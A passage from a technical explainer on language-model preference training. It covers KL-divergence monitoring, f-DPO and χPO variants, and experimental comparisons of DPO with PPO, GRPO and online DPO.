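3. **Measure early and often.** Quality can peak within the first quarter of an epoch, so a single check at the end may miss the best checkpoint. At each one, generate responses, score them with both models and average the total log-ratios. Record the standard error too. If the log-ratios have a standard deviation of 20, 400 independent responses give a standard error of 1.
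4. **Look beyond the average.** A KL of 50 on 1% of prompts adds only 0.5 to the overall figure. List the prompts with the highest averages and read the responses with the largest log-ratios, since these are the ones that the reference would have been least likely to write.
5. **Judge the same responses.** Compare them with the reference model's responses to the same prompts, using people or a model that played no part in labelling the training data. Plot the win rate against √KL for every checkpoint and every β. If the curve has turned down, use a checkpoint from before the peak.
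6. **Compare the drift with the gain.** A policy improves on the reference under the original objective only if its average reward has risen by more than β times the KL. At β = 0.05, a KL of 69 requires a gain of 3.4, which corresponds to people preferring one response to another 97% of the time. This is a rough guide, and it applies only to the standard loss, not to the length-normalised one.

No KL value is safe for every model, and even a low value does not rule out a flaw in the reward. In Ziegler and colleagues' study, for example, the reward was flawed because the labellers liked copied sentences.

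If the KL is too high, the log-ratio gaps on the stored pairs help identify the cause. Very large gaps suggest one-sided labels, in which case the developer can stop earlier, lower the learning rate or switch to IPO. If the gaps are modest but the KL is high, as in the example with a gap of 0.69 and a KL of 4.2, the policy has probably moved to responses that the data don't cover. IPO would not help then, because its loss doesn't measure that movement either. The developer needs labelled pairs from the current policy or a penalty on the policy's measured KL, as in Song and colleagues' HyPO.

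## Replacing reverse KL with another divergence

The DPO derivation also works with some penalties other than reverse KL. *Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced f-DPO, which extends the derivation to many of the f-divergences. These measure the difference between two distributions by applying a function f to the ratio of their probabilities.

Researchers replace reverse KL for two main reasons. Some want the trained model to keep more of the reference model's variety, which requires a heavy penalty when a response's probability falls close to zero. Others want to prevent over-optimisation by heavily penalising responses whose probability rises far above its reference value.

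### From the log-ratio to f′

Fix a prompt x and let u(y) = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). An f-divergence has the form

D_f(π, π_ref) = Σ π_ref(y|x) f(u(y))

where f is convex and f(1) = 0. Setting f(u) = u log u gives reverse KL, because π_ref times u is π.

The objective is the average reward minus β times D_f. Adding a little probability to a response earns r(x, y) per unit and increases the penalty by β f′(u(y)) per unit. At the best policy, moving probability from one response to another can't raise the score. The net gain must therefore be the same for every response that has some probability:

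r(x, y) − β f′(u(y)) = λ(x)

The number λ(x) takes whatever value makes the probabilities add up to 1. Both responses in a pair share it, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry model as β log Z(x) did. The loss is

−log σ( β f′(u(y_w)) − β f′(u(y_l)) )

For reverse KL, f′(u) = log u + 1. The ones cancel, which leaves the DPO loss.

### Why f′ must be undefined at zero

The equation for λ(x) holds only for responses to which the optimal policy gives positive probability. If the policy gives a response zero probability, that response's reward is β f′(0) + λ(x) − s(y), where s(y) ≥ 0. Because s(y) can differ between responses, it doesn't cancel when one reward is subtracted from another, and it can't be determined from the policy's probabilities.

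Wang and colleagues rule this out by requiring f′ to be undefined at zero. For the divergences they use, f′(u) falls to −∞ as u approaches zero, so raising a response's probability from zero initially reduces the penalty at an unlimited rate. The best policy therefore never assigns zero probability to a response that the reference can produce, and every shortfall is zero. Their theorem also requires f′ to be invertible, so that each implicit reward corresponds to a single ratio.

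| Penalty | f′(u) | As u approaches 0 | Does f-DPO work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | log u + 1 | −∞ | Yes |
| Forward KL | −1/u | −∞ | Yes |
| Jensen-Shannon | log(2u/(1 + u)) | −∞ | Yes |
| α-divergence, 0 < α < 1 | (1 − u^(−α))/α | −∞ | Yes |
| Chi-squared | 2(u − 1) | −2 | No |
| Total variation | ½ if u > 1, −½ if u < 1 | −½ | No |

The Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence is based on each policy's KL divergence from the average of the two policies. The α-divergences run from reverse KL, as α approaches 0, to forward KL at α = 1.

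The three-response example shows how chi-squared fails. The reference probabilities are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the rewards are (0, 1, 2). With a chi-squared penalty and β = 0.1, the best policy is (0, 0.375, 0.625), so the ratios to the reference probabilities are (0, 1.25, 6.25). The formula in the loss gives a reward gap of 0.1 × 2 × 1.25 = 0.25 between the first two responses, but the true gap is 1. To match the true gaps among all three responses, a policy would have to give the first response a negative probability.

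Total variation fails more completely because its f′ takes only two values. The margin can then only be −β, 0 or β, so it has no useful gradient.

### What forward KL asks for

Solving the equation for forward KL gives

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × β/(λ(x) − r(x, y))

where λ(x) is higher than any of the rewards. In the three-response example, the target policy is about (0.145, 0.140, 0.715) at β = 0.5 and (0.03, 0.03, 0.94) at β = 0.1.

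Forward KL leaves the inferior responses with much more probability than reverse KL does. At β = 0.1 they make up 6% of the output, compared with about 0.014% under reverse KL, because their share shrinks roughly in proportion to β instead of exponentially. The best response still dominates, and at β = 0.5 forward KL gives it a probability of 0.715, compared with 0.66 under reverse KL. Forward KL keeps the worst response from disappearing but does little to stop the best one from growing, because −1/u levels off as u increases.

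Changing the divergence also doesn't make a rare answer more likely relative to an equally good common one. Under every penalty in the table for which f-DPO works, two responses with the same reward have the same f′(u) and therefore the same u. The ratio of their probabilities thus stays the same as in the reference model, as it does under reverse KL.

### The f-DPO experiments

Wang and colleagues used models that are small and old by current standards. In one test, they trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the reward. At the same divergence from the reference model, f-DPO earned more reward than PPO, even though PPO trained directly on the classifier's scores.

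Forward KL and JS penalties varied much more than reverse KL penalties when the researchers subtracted them from the reward. This made the value model hard to train, which explains part of PPO's trouble with these divergences. PPO did better with them when the researchers applied the penalty as a separate loss.

They also trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's dialogues with each of six penalties, then sampled 25 responses to each test prompt at temperature 1. They used accuracy to measure alignment with the preference labels, and picking a response from each pair at random would score 50%. Distinct-2 is the number of distinct two-word sequences divided by the total number, so higher values mean more variety.

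| Penalty | Accuracy | Entropy | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 67.2% | 12.25 | 0.151 |
| JS | 66.8% | 12.31 | 0.159 |
| α = 0.3 | 59.8% | 12.85 | 0.199 |
| α = 0.5 | 61.7% | 12.90 | 0.206 |
| α = 0.7 | 57.4% | 12.98 | 0.202 |
| Forward KL | 54.3% | 13.01 | 0.210 |

Forward KL gave the most variety, but its accuracy was only about four points above chance. Much of that variety may mean only that the model learned little from the preferences. The results also don't show whether reverse KL with a larger β would have given the same trade-off between variety and accuracy.

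Sampling temperature affected diversity far more than switching to forward KL did. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.4 increased the reverse KL model's distinct-2 score from 0.151 to 0.657, while the switch at temperature 1 increased it only to 0.210. Some of the extra variety at 1.4 is probably garbled text, since the diversity scores don't measure quality.

JS is the best-supported alternative. It lowered accuracy by 0.4 points, and on MT-Bench GPT-4 preferred its answers to those of the reverse KL model. GPT-4 also ranked JS above the α-divergence, with forward KL slightly behind. However, JS increased variety only slightly.

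The paper's last experiment concerns calibration, which is how well a model's stated probabilities match how often it is right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average mismatch. Wang and colleagues prove that

ECE(π) − ECE(π_ref) ≤ 2 E[√(2 KL(π‖π_ref))]

so a policy that stays close to a well-calibrated reference is also well calibrated. The bound is very loose. An ECE can't exceed 1, so for a single prompt the bound is uninformative once the KL passes 0.125, and Song and colleagues measured KLs of 27 to 69 in summarisation. In the experiment, calibration got worse as training continued, and raising β from 0.1 to 0.3 or 0.9 limited the damage. This is evidence for a stronger penalty, but it doesn't single out one divergence as best.

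### Why KL may be too weak for stored data

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) address the other problem, over-optimisation, in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. They argue that it often happens because methods such as DPO use stored preference data badly, rather than because the data contain too little information. In their account, KL grows too slowly when a policy moves to responses that the data barely cover.

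Their preferred measure is the chi-squared divergence, which they define with a factor of one half:

χ²(π‖π_ref) = ½ Σ π_ref(y|x) (u(y) − 1)²

The earlier coverage example, with reference probabilities of (0.4995, 0.4995, 0.001), shows how KL and chi-squared differ. For the harmless policy (0.666, 0.333, 0.001), both are about 0.06. For the policy that moved 70% of its probability to the unlabelled response, KL is 4.2 and chi-squared is about 245. At β = 0.1, the chi-squared penalty is over 24, while the KL penalty is 0.42, which a modest error in the reward could outweigh.

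Chi-squared also has a direct connection to reward errors. Suppose a learned reward has a root-mean-square error of ε on the reference model's responses. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, its average error on the policy's responses is at most ε√C(π), where

C(π) = E_π[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] = 1 + 2χ²(π‖π_ref)

For the policy that moved to the unlabelled response, C is 490, so an error of 0.1 on the reference's responses could become an error of 2.2 on the policy's own. KL gives no comparable guarantee, because it can stay small while C becomes very large.

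### The χPO loss

Plain chi-squared fails the test at zero, so Huang, Zhan and colleagues add reverse KL to it. The combined function is f(u) = ½(u − 1)² + u log u, and its derivative is

f′(u) = u + log u

Chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO) replaces each log-ratio, log u, in the DPO loss with u + log u. The log term keeps every response's probability above zero, so λ(x) cancels, and the u term restrains large increases in probability. χPO also clips the margin to a fixed range, which stops extreme ratios from dominating.

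If rewards lie between 0 and R, the target policy under KL can make a response up to about exp(R/β) times as likely as under the reference. The mixed penalty limits this to about 1 + R/β. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limits are 22,026 and 11.

At β = 0.1, the three-response target becomes about (0.00003, 0.19, 0.81). The middle response gets 19% of the probability, whereas reverse KL would give it almost none. The worst response still gets far less than the 3% it has under forward KL.

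A limit on increases is a drawback when good answers are rare. Suppose the reference gives a correct answer 1% of the time, with a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. The target policies then give correct answers this often:

| Penalty | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 99.6% | over 99.9% |
| Forward KL | 90% | 99% |
| Mixed chi-squared | 9% | 93% |

A developer who keeps the old β when switching to χPO may therefore see little improvement. The caution has no benefit in this example because the reward is correct, but it helps when a high reward for a rare response might be an error.

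The new term has less effect on training than the formula suggests. The gradient of the χPO margin is

β [(1 + u_w) ∇log π(y_w|x) − (1 + u_l) ∇log π(y_l|x)]

where u_w and u_l are the ratios for the preferred and rejected responses. If the preferred response becomes more likely, its coefficient grows, so the margin reaches a given size with a smaller change in probability. But if both responses become much less likely, both coefficients approach β, and χPO behaves like DPO. In the earlier pair with log-ratios of −5 and −18, both methods give a margin of 1.3 at β = 0.1. The loss still doesn't measure where the lost probability went.

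### Pessimism and single-policy coverage

Pessimism in offline reinforcement learning means judging a policy by the worst reward that is still plausible given the data. This lowers a policy's score more the more it relies on responses that are rare in the data. The chi-squared penalty has a similar effect because it grows with C(π), which bounds how far the reward could be wrong.

Let A(π) be a policy's average true reward, π̂ the policy that χPO finds, and π† any policy to compare it with. For a suitable β, Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

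A(π†) − A(π̂) ≤ c B e^(2R) √( C(π†) log(|Π|/δ) / n )

Here n is the number of preference pairs, |Π| is the number of policies under consideration, B is a limit on the gaps between implicit rewards, and c is a constant. In words, χPO does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well, and the shortfall shrinks as 1/√n.

χPO's guarantee depends on C(π†), the coverage of the comparison policy alone, which is called single-policy coverage. Song and colleagues' guarantee for DPO instead needs good coverage of every policy that training might choose. The reference model has a C of 1, so with enough data χPO can't end up much worse than the model it started from.

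The proof works because the penalty grows faster than the possible error. The learned reward may overestimate the trained policy by about ε√C(π̂), while the penalty subtracts about βC(π̂)/2. The overestimate minus the penalty never exceeds ε²/(2β), however far the policy moves. A larger β reduces this error but also penalizes good policies more, by about βC(π†), so β has to balance the two.

Their example has four responses. A safe response has a reward of 0.5, and the reference model gives it half the time. Two responses are rare, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0. The fourth is common and has a reward of 0. The dataset may contain neither rare response, so training could learn a reward that mixes up the two rare responses.

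With 100 pairs and β = 0.1, the reference gives each rare response 0.5% of the time. If the learned reward has the rare responses the wrong way round, the resulting policies are:

| Policy | Safe response | Bad rare response | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50% | 0.5% | 0.26 |
| DPO | 40% | 60% | 0.20 |
| χPO | 93% | 3% | 0.47 |

DPO ends up worse than the reference policy and makes both common responses less likely, although they are the only responses in the data. χPO makes the safe response more likely, even though its learned reward has the same error as DPO's.

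In this small example, increasing β to 0.2 recovers much of the lost reward, bringing DPO's average to 0.42. Huang, Zhan and colleagues use a more elaborate example to prove that sometimes no value of β gives DPO the guarantee that χPO has. They also show that adding a supervised term to DPO, a common remedy for falling log-probabilities, doesn't provide this guarantee in general.

### How χPO did in practice

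Huang, Zhan and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on TL;DR summarisation. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model with three random seeds, and GPT-4o compared the final summaries with a baseline. The table gives win rates and standard errors.

| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3% | 55.8 ± 2.1% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6% | 50.3 ± 0.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6% | 38.0 ± 0.7% |
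| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6% | 14.7 ± 3.9% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3% | 3.4 ± 1.5% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8% | 0.5 ± 0.2% |

χPO and DPO perform about equally at the usual setting of β = 0.05 and one epoch. χPO tolerates long training and a small β, which badly degrade DPO. It also had a lower KL divergence from the reference model at the same β. The paper describes χPO as robust over two orders of magnitude of β, but the two values in the table differ by only a factor of ten.

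The experiment doesn't show that χPO beats a well-tuned DPO run that stops at the right time. DPO peaked at about half an epoch in these tests. But a method that fails less badly is still useful to a developer who can't do much tuning.

The theory also has limits:

- It assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the pairs come from the reference model, and that the network can represent the target policy.
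- The limit B on implicit reward gaps has to hold for every response. A real network has no such limit unless the developer imposes one, and clipping the margin on stored pairs doesn't impose it elsewhere.
- The factor e^(2R) is about 22,000 if rewards span a range of 5, so the guarantee may require an impractical amount of data.
- The best β depends on C(π†), which is unknown. A setting that needs no such knowledge gives a weaker bound, with C(π†) in place of its square root.

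The χPO paper proves that if preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, no algorithm can have a guarantee based on single-policy coverage alone. It offers an iterative version of χPO for that case, but this version needs broader coverage.

### Does forward KL preserve variety in online training?

The strongest recent claims for forward KL come from online training with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check marks each answer right or wrong. This training often raises a model's chance of succeeding on one attempt (Pass@1) but leaves unchanged, or even lowers, its chance of succeeding at least once in many attempts (Pass@k).

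In *The Choice of Divergence* (2025, later published at ICLR 2026), Li, Zhou and colleagues blame reverse KL for part of this loss. They found that models trained with reverse KL, or with no penalty, solved only about 85% of the problems they could solve before training. On tasks unlike the training data, models trained with reverse KL did worse than those trained with no penalty.

Their method, Diversity-Preserving Hybrid RL (DPH-RL), works as follows:

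1. Before training, sample several answers to each prompt from the original model.
2. Put prompts that the model nearly always gets right in one set and the harder ones in another.
3. Draw one more answer to each easy prompt, and keep the prompt in that set only if the answer is correct.
4. On hard prompts, train for reward with no divergence penalty.
5. On easy prompts, ignore the reward and reduce the forward KL or JS divergence from the original model, using the stored answers.

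With forward KL, the last step amounts to supervised fine-tuning on the model's own earlier correct answers, which Li and colleagues call rehearsal. Because these answers are stored, the reference model doesn't have to run during training, which saves compute. DPH-RL improved both Pass@1 and Pass@k over GRPO on mathematics and database queries, with Llama and Qwen models of 7 to 32 billion parameters.

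These results are clearer evidence for rehearsal than for forward KL as a general penalty. DPH-RL changes which prompts have a penalty, removes the reward from easy prompts and filters out wrong answers, so the direction of KL is only one of several differences from ordinary GRPO. The target policy also gives little reason to blame reverse KL, since equally rewarded answers keep their reference odds under either direction.

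*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* points the other way. Its tests on Qwen3-1.7B used Pass@16, a measure on which forward KL ought to do well if it preserves useful variety. With the same type of KL estimate in each direction, *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* reports:

| Benchmark | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 84.8% | 75.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 32.2% | 22.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 11.8% | 18.9% |
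| AMC 2023 | 79.2% | 70.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 58.6% | 53.1% |
| MinervaMath | 48.0% | 46.4% |

Reverse KL won on five of the six. A difference in sampling may explain some of the disagreement with Li and colleagues. Their method measures forward KL on stored answers from the original model, which include kinds of answer the new policy no longer gives. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* estimates forward KL from the policy's own answers, where those kinds rarely appear.

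A more basic objection is that no fixed penalty rules out collapse, in which training concentrates on one strategy. A strategy here is a group of solutions that parameter updates tend to strengthen or weaken together. In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) prove that under a KL or JS penalty, the best policy gives nearly all its probability to one strategy if the reward gap between the top two strategies is large enough compared with β.

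Their theorem doesn't specify the direction of the KL in the main text, but the formula for forward KL leads to the same conclusion. Since λ(x) is higher than the best reward, the inferior responses have a total probability of at most β divided by the gap between the best and second-best rewards. Collapse can therefore still occur under forward KL, but it requires a larger gap. If the reference gives the better of two responses 10% of the time, raising this to 99% takes a reward gap of about 7β under reverse KL and 90β under forward KL.

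In one set of experiments, training runs with a KL or JS penalty eventually suffered the same sudden loss of accuracy as runs without a penalty. Across four benchmarks with Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, JS scored higher in three of the eight comparisons and KL in five, so neither had a consistent advantage.

Their own method scored highest in all eight. It prompts the model to use several solution methods and penalises training that strengthens some much more than others. This targets variety directly, instead of relying on closeness to the reference to preserve it.

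### When less variety is better

In *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization*, Omura, Fujita and Kataoka (2025) want DPO to produce a more concentrated distribution. They point out that minimising reverse KL doesn't always fit just one peak of the target distribution. When they fitted a single bell curve to a distribution with two peaks, the curve could still spread across both.

Their method, H-DPO, multiplies the entropy term in reverse KL by a weight w. A value below 1 favours a sharper policy. The loss becomes

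−log σ( wβ log(π(y_w|x)/π(y_l|x)) − β log(π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) )

and the target policy is proportional to

π_ref(y|x)^(1/w) exp(r(x, y)/(wβ))

Slocum and colleagues' SPL also gives entropy its own weight, but they use it to increase variety. Unlike an f-divergence, this kind of penalty changes the odds between equally good responses. If the odds between two correct answers are 9 to 1 under the reference model, they become 11.5 to 1 with an entropy weight of w = 0.9 and 7.4 to 1 with w = 1.1.

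Omura and colleagues trained a Mistral 7B model on UltraFeedback with three random seeds:

| Method | GSM8K | HumanEval | MMLU-Pro | IFEval | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO (w = 1) | 26.4 | 28.8 | 31.8 | 59.6 | 1.32 |
| H-DPO, w = 0.95 | 27.8 | 30.7 | 32.4 | 60.2 | 1.22 |
| H-DPO, w = 0.9 | 28.8 | 29.6 | 32.3 | 60.9 | 1.11 |
| H-DPO, w = 0.8 | 28.7 | 27.8 | 31.9 | 59.9 | 0.98 |

A slightly sharper policy scored higher on all four tests. The gains on GSM8K are within or close to the variation between seeds, but most of the other gains exceed it. The clearest gain is on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, where w = 0.95 gained 1.9 points.

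A policy that is sharper at temperature 1 can still produce as much variety, because a developer can raise the temperature. At equal accuracy on MMLU-Pro, the models with smaller w had higher entropy. They also did better than DPO on GSM8K with many attempts. On HumanEval, however, w = 1.1 did best with more than 100 attempts. This makes sense for programming, where many different solutions can be correct and another attempt is more useful if it differs from earlier ones.

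### Which penalty to choose

The evidence is too thin to replace reverse KL as the default for DPO. The alternatives suit particular aims:

| Aim | Option | Tested in | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little more variety | JS | DPO | Weak: small gain on one old model |
| Much more variety | α-divergence or forward KL | DPO | Weak: large loss of accuracy |
| Less harm from long runs or a small β | Mixed chi-squared (χPO) | DPO | Strong theory under its assumptions, one small experiment |
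| More accurate single answers | H-DPO with w of 0.9 to 0.95 | DPO | Moderate: small gains on four tests |
| Keeping skills the model already has | Forward KL or JS on stored correct answers | Online training | Moderate for the whole method, disputed for the divergence |

A developer who mainly wants more varied responses should first try a higher sampling temperature or a larger β, since neither requires a new loss. χPO is most attractive when collecting new responses is impossible and the data cover only part of what the policy might generate.

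The same β penalizes changes by different amounts under each divergence. For small changes in probability, JS as defined in f-DPO is half as strong as reverse KL, and χPO's mixed chi-squared penalty is twice as strong. To match reverse KL at β = 0.1, a search could therefore start near β = 0.2 for JS and 0.05 for χPO. This scaling doesn't hold for larger changes, so a fair comparison needs several values of β for each penalty, with quality plotted against the measured reverse KL.

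## Deciding between DPO and online reinforcement learning

Changing the divergence changes how DPO uses its stored responses, but DPO still learns only from them. Online reinforcement learning (RL) generates and scores new responses throughout training. The first comparisons suggested that this extra work did not help. Most later ones favour online training, although DPO gets much of the same benefit when it also trains on new responses.

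### What each method needs

The loss and the source of the responses are separate choices. A developer can apply the DPO loss to new responses, which gives online DPO. GRPO, normally an online method, can also run offline. *Humanline* (2025) describes a version that treats each stored preference pair as a group of two responses.

In its usual form, GRPO samples a group of new responses to each prompt and sets each response's advantage to its reward minus the group's average. If one of four responses is correct and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the correct response has an advantage of 0.75 and the others have −0.25. The group average replaces PPO's value model.

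| Method | Models in training | Fixed models | New responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Policy | Reference | None |
| Online DPO | Policy | Reference, reward model | Two or more per prompt |
| GRPO | Policy | Reward model, plus a reference if there is a KL penalty | A group per prompt |
| PPO | Policy, value model | Reference, reward model | One or more per prompt |

PPO's value model is typically about as large as the policy (*Improving HPC Code Generation Capability of LLMs via Online Reinforcement Learning*, 2026), so dropping it saves a lot of memory. If a program can check the answers, it can replace the reward model too. Generating the responses still needs its own hardware. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) used 32 GPUs to train an 8-billion-parameter model and at least 8 more to generate its responses.

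PPO also has more settings that can ruin a run. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, trained a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model on APPS, a set of programming problems. They added three techniques one at a time and measured how many introductory problems the model solved within five attempts:

| Version | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Before PPO | 38.6% |
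| Basic PPO | 18.0% |
| With advantages rescaled in each batch | 38.1% |
| With larger batches as well | 42.3% |
| With a reference that slowly follows the policy as well | 44.4% |

A developer who tried only basic PPO would have concluded that PPO harms the model. DPO is sensitive to β and the learning rate, but it has fewer settings to get right than PPO.

Online training takes more work than DPO, but it can use prompts that nobody has labelled. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran PPO on the questions from GSM8K's training set, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model to score the answers. Accuracy on the test questions rose from 46% to 62%. A broader mixture of extra mathematics and coding prompts did not improve average performance, so the benefit came from matching the prompts to the test.

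### The 2023 experiments

When Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO, they compared it with PPO. In their most controlled test, GPT-2 Large continued film reviews, and a sentiment classifier supplied both the preference labels and the true reward. They did 22 training runs, including PPO with four KL targets and DPO with four values of β. Every 100 steps, they measured the policy's average reward and its reverse KL from the reference. DPO achieved higher reward than PPO at every KL, even when PPO trained directly on the classifier's scores.

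Both methods have the same target policy, so DPO's lead means the PPO runs had not reached the best available trade-off between reward and KL. This is evidence that PPO is hard to optimise. It is weaker evidence about how well training on stored data works, because the task was narrow and the pairs came from the starting model, which is the easiest case for DPO.

The second test used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. Both figures are for a sampling temperature of 0, and PPO's quality fell more at higher temperatures. The same models then summarised news articles, which neither had trained on. DPO won 36% of comparisons with the human-written summaries and PPO won 26%.

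People also compared the two models' summaries of Reddit posts directly and chose DPO's 58% of the time, in 272 judgements. If those judgements were independent, the standard error is about 3 points, so DPO's lead is probably real but small. For the same comparison, GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries 47% of the time when asked which was better, and 54% when the instructions also mentioned conciseness.

The dialogue experiment had no matched PPO run. Rafailov and colleagues tried a publicly available PPO model but found no prompt or temperature at which it beat the base Pythia-2.8B model. So they compared DPO with the best of 128 sampled responses, as judged by a reward model, and DPO did about as well. This was a reasonable substitute, but it doesn't show how a well-tuned PPO model would have done.

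The experiments showed that DPO could compete with the PPO runs of the time on models of up to 6 billion parameters. They left open whether better PPO runs would beat DPO, and Xu and colleagues' results on APPS suggest that they might.

### Better-tuned PPO against DPO

Xu and colleagues used their improved PPO on dialogue, safety and programming. They also tested iterated DPO, which generates new responses, labels them and trains again. The safety test measures the share of safe responses to risky questions. CodeContests is a harder set of programming problems than APPS.

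| Test | Before | DPO | Iterated DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, score from a separate reward model | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| Safety | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| APPS, introductory problems | 38.6% | – | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| CodeContests | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

The dialogue and safety models started from Llama 2 7B, and the programming models from Code Llama 34B. In dialogue, GPT-4 preferred PPO's response 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, with the rest tied. The safety percentages don't measure helpfulness, on which both DPO models scored lower than the model before training, while PPO scored much higher.

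DPO scored zero on CodeContests in a failed run in which the model wrote many meaningless pieces of code. It was trained on pairs of correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, whereas PPO was trained on test results for the policy's own programs, so the comparison changes both the data and the algorithm. PPO did not always improve on supervised fine-tuning either. It did slightly worse on introductory APPS problems with the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama.

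The safety experiments show more directly how much DPO depends on its data. When Xu and colleagues started from a model trained on general instructions, DPO gave safe responses 55.4% of the time. Fine-tuning that model on safe responses from the preference dataset before DPO raised this to 71.8%. PPO reached 99.5% without this extra fine-tuning.

Ivison and colleagues found a much smaller gap. They trained the 13-billion-parameter Tulu 2 model with DPO and PPO on the same labelled pairs from each of five datasets, then averaged the results over 11 benchmarks. PPO scored 0.7 points higher on average, a statistically significant difference.

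| Skill | PPO minus DPO, in points |
|---|---|
| Coding | +2.9 |
| Safety | +2.3 |
| Reasoning | +1.3 |
| Instruction following | +0.1 |
| Factual knowledge | −0.1 |
| Truthfulness | −2.5 |

PPO's advantage is most consistent in coding, where it led on all five datasets. Its safety advantage comes almost entirely from one dataset, Chatbot Arena, where it led by 12.1 points. On the other four, PPO was on average slightly less safe than DPO.

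The choice of data affected scores far more than the choice of algorithm did. Across 14 datasets, DPO's average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. On the best dataset, replacing DPO with PPO raised the score from 61.0 to 62.2, and using a 70-billion-parameter reward model with PPO raised it to 62.8.

### The same loss on stored and new responses

PPO and DPO differ in their loss as well as their data, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of new responses. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* by using the IPO loss for both online and offline training.

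Like Gao and colleagues, they used a "gold" model in place of human labellers. This 11-billion-parameter preference model labelled four datasets, covering summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. Offline training used the labelled pairs directly, while online training used them to fit a smaller preference model, which then labelled new responses from the current policy. The policies had 770 million parameters, and the gold model judged their responses.

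Tang and colleagues compared online and offline training on four datasets. Online training reached a higher peak win rate on all four and generally did better at the same KL from the starting model. Its lead was larger for summarisation and helpfulness than for the other two. Online training led even though they kept one configuration for it and tried several learning rates, penalty strengths and run lengths for offline training. Both eventually over-optimised, and their win rates fell as the KL grew. Using larger policies, with up to 11 billion parameters, narrowed the gap only slowly.

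### Iterated and online DPO

A developer can keep the DPO loss and still train on new responses. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual steps:

1. Generate several responses to each prompt from the current policy.
2. Score them with a reward model.
3. Pair the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one.
4. Apply the DPO loss to these pairs.
5. Return to the first step with the updated policy.

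Online DPO generates and labels new responses at every update, while iterated DPO trains on a large batch before generating the next. Both require a reward model or another source of preference labels, but neither requires a value model.

The choice of reference affects how far the model can drift over several rounds. Xu and colleagues used the model from the previous round, so the total drift can keep growing, as it can in TR-DPO. Keeping the original model as the reference leaves the target unchanged, so extra rounds only improve the data. Lanchantin and colleagues tried both, keeping the reference fixed in some runs and changing it in others whenever they updated the model that generated the responses.

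In Xu and colleagues' safety test, the share of safe responses was 86.7% after one round, 99.7% after two, and 99.9% after both three and four. Additional rounds barely changed helpfulness, which remained a weakness.

Lanchantin and colleagues tested how often the model that generates the responses needs to be updated. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and varied the number of training steps before the generating model received the policy's latest weights. For mathematics, a program checked the answers, and each pair had one correct and one incorrect solution. For chat, a reward model picked the best and worst responses. Offline DPO used the same labelling methods, but all its responses came from the original model.

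| Method | Updates between refreshes | Math500 accuracy | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| Offline DPO | Never refreshed | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9% | – |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | – | 78.7% |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7% | 83.1% |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1% | 75.2% |

On mathematics, the online and semi-online methods all beat offline DPO by 3.5 to 5.2 points, but their scores are too close to one another to rank because the standard errors are more than a point. In chat, their lead over offline DPO is much larger, and online DPO also beat GRPO. Refreshing the responses every 100 updates was enough for mathematics, so a developer can generate a large batch in parallel instead of waiting for new text at every step.

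Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, found that the gap between DPO and online reinforcement learning depends on the task and the model. Li trained Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K with a shared codebase. At 1.5 billion parameters, one version of GRPO scored 58.0% on GSM8K and DPO scored 49.1%. On MATH, which has harder problems, five training methods, including these two, scored within 0.54 points of each other. At half a billion parameters, DPO scored slightly higher on GSM8K, 34.0% to 32.5%.

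Li attributes much of the advantage on GSM8K to answer format, which is scored strictly. Online training also didn't always work well. Two other versions of GRPO scored 39.6% and 5.2% on GSM8K at 1.5 billion parameters. Li ran no online methods on the larger models, so it's unclear from this study whether the gap closes as models get larger.

### Adding a second KL penalty

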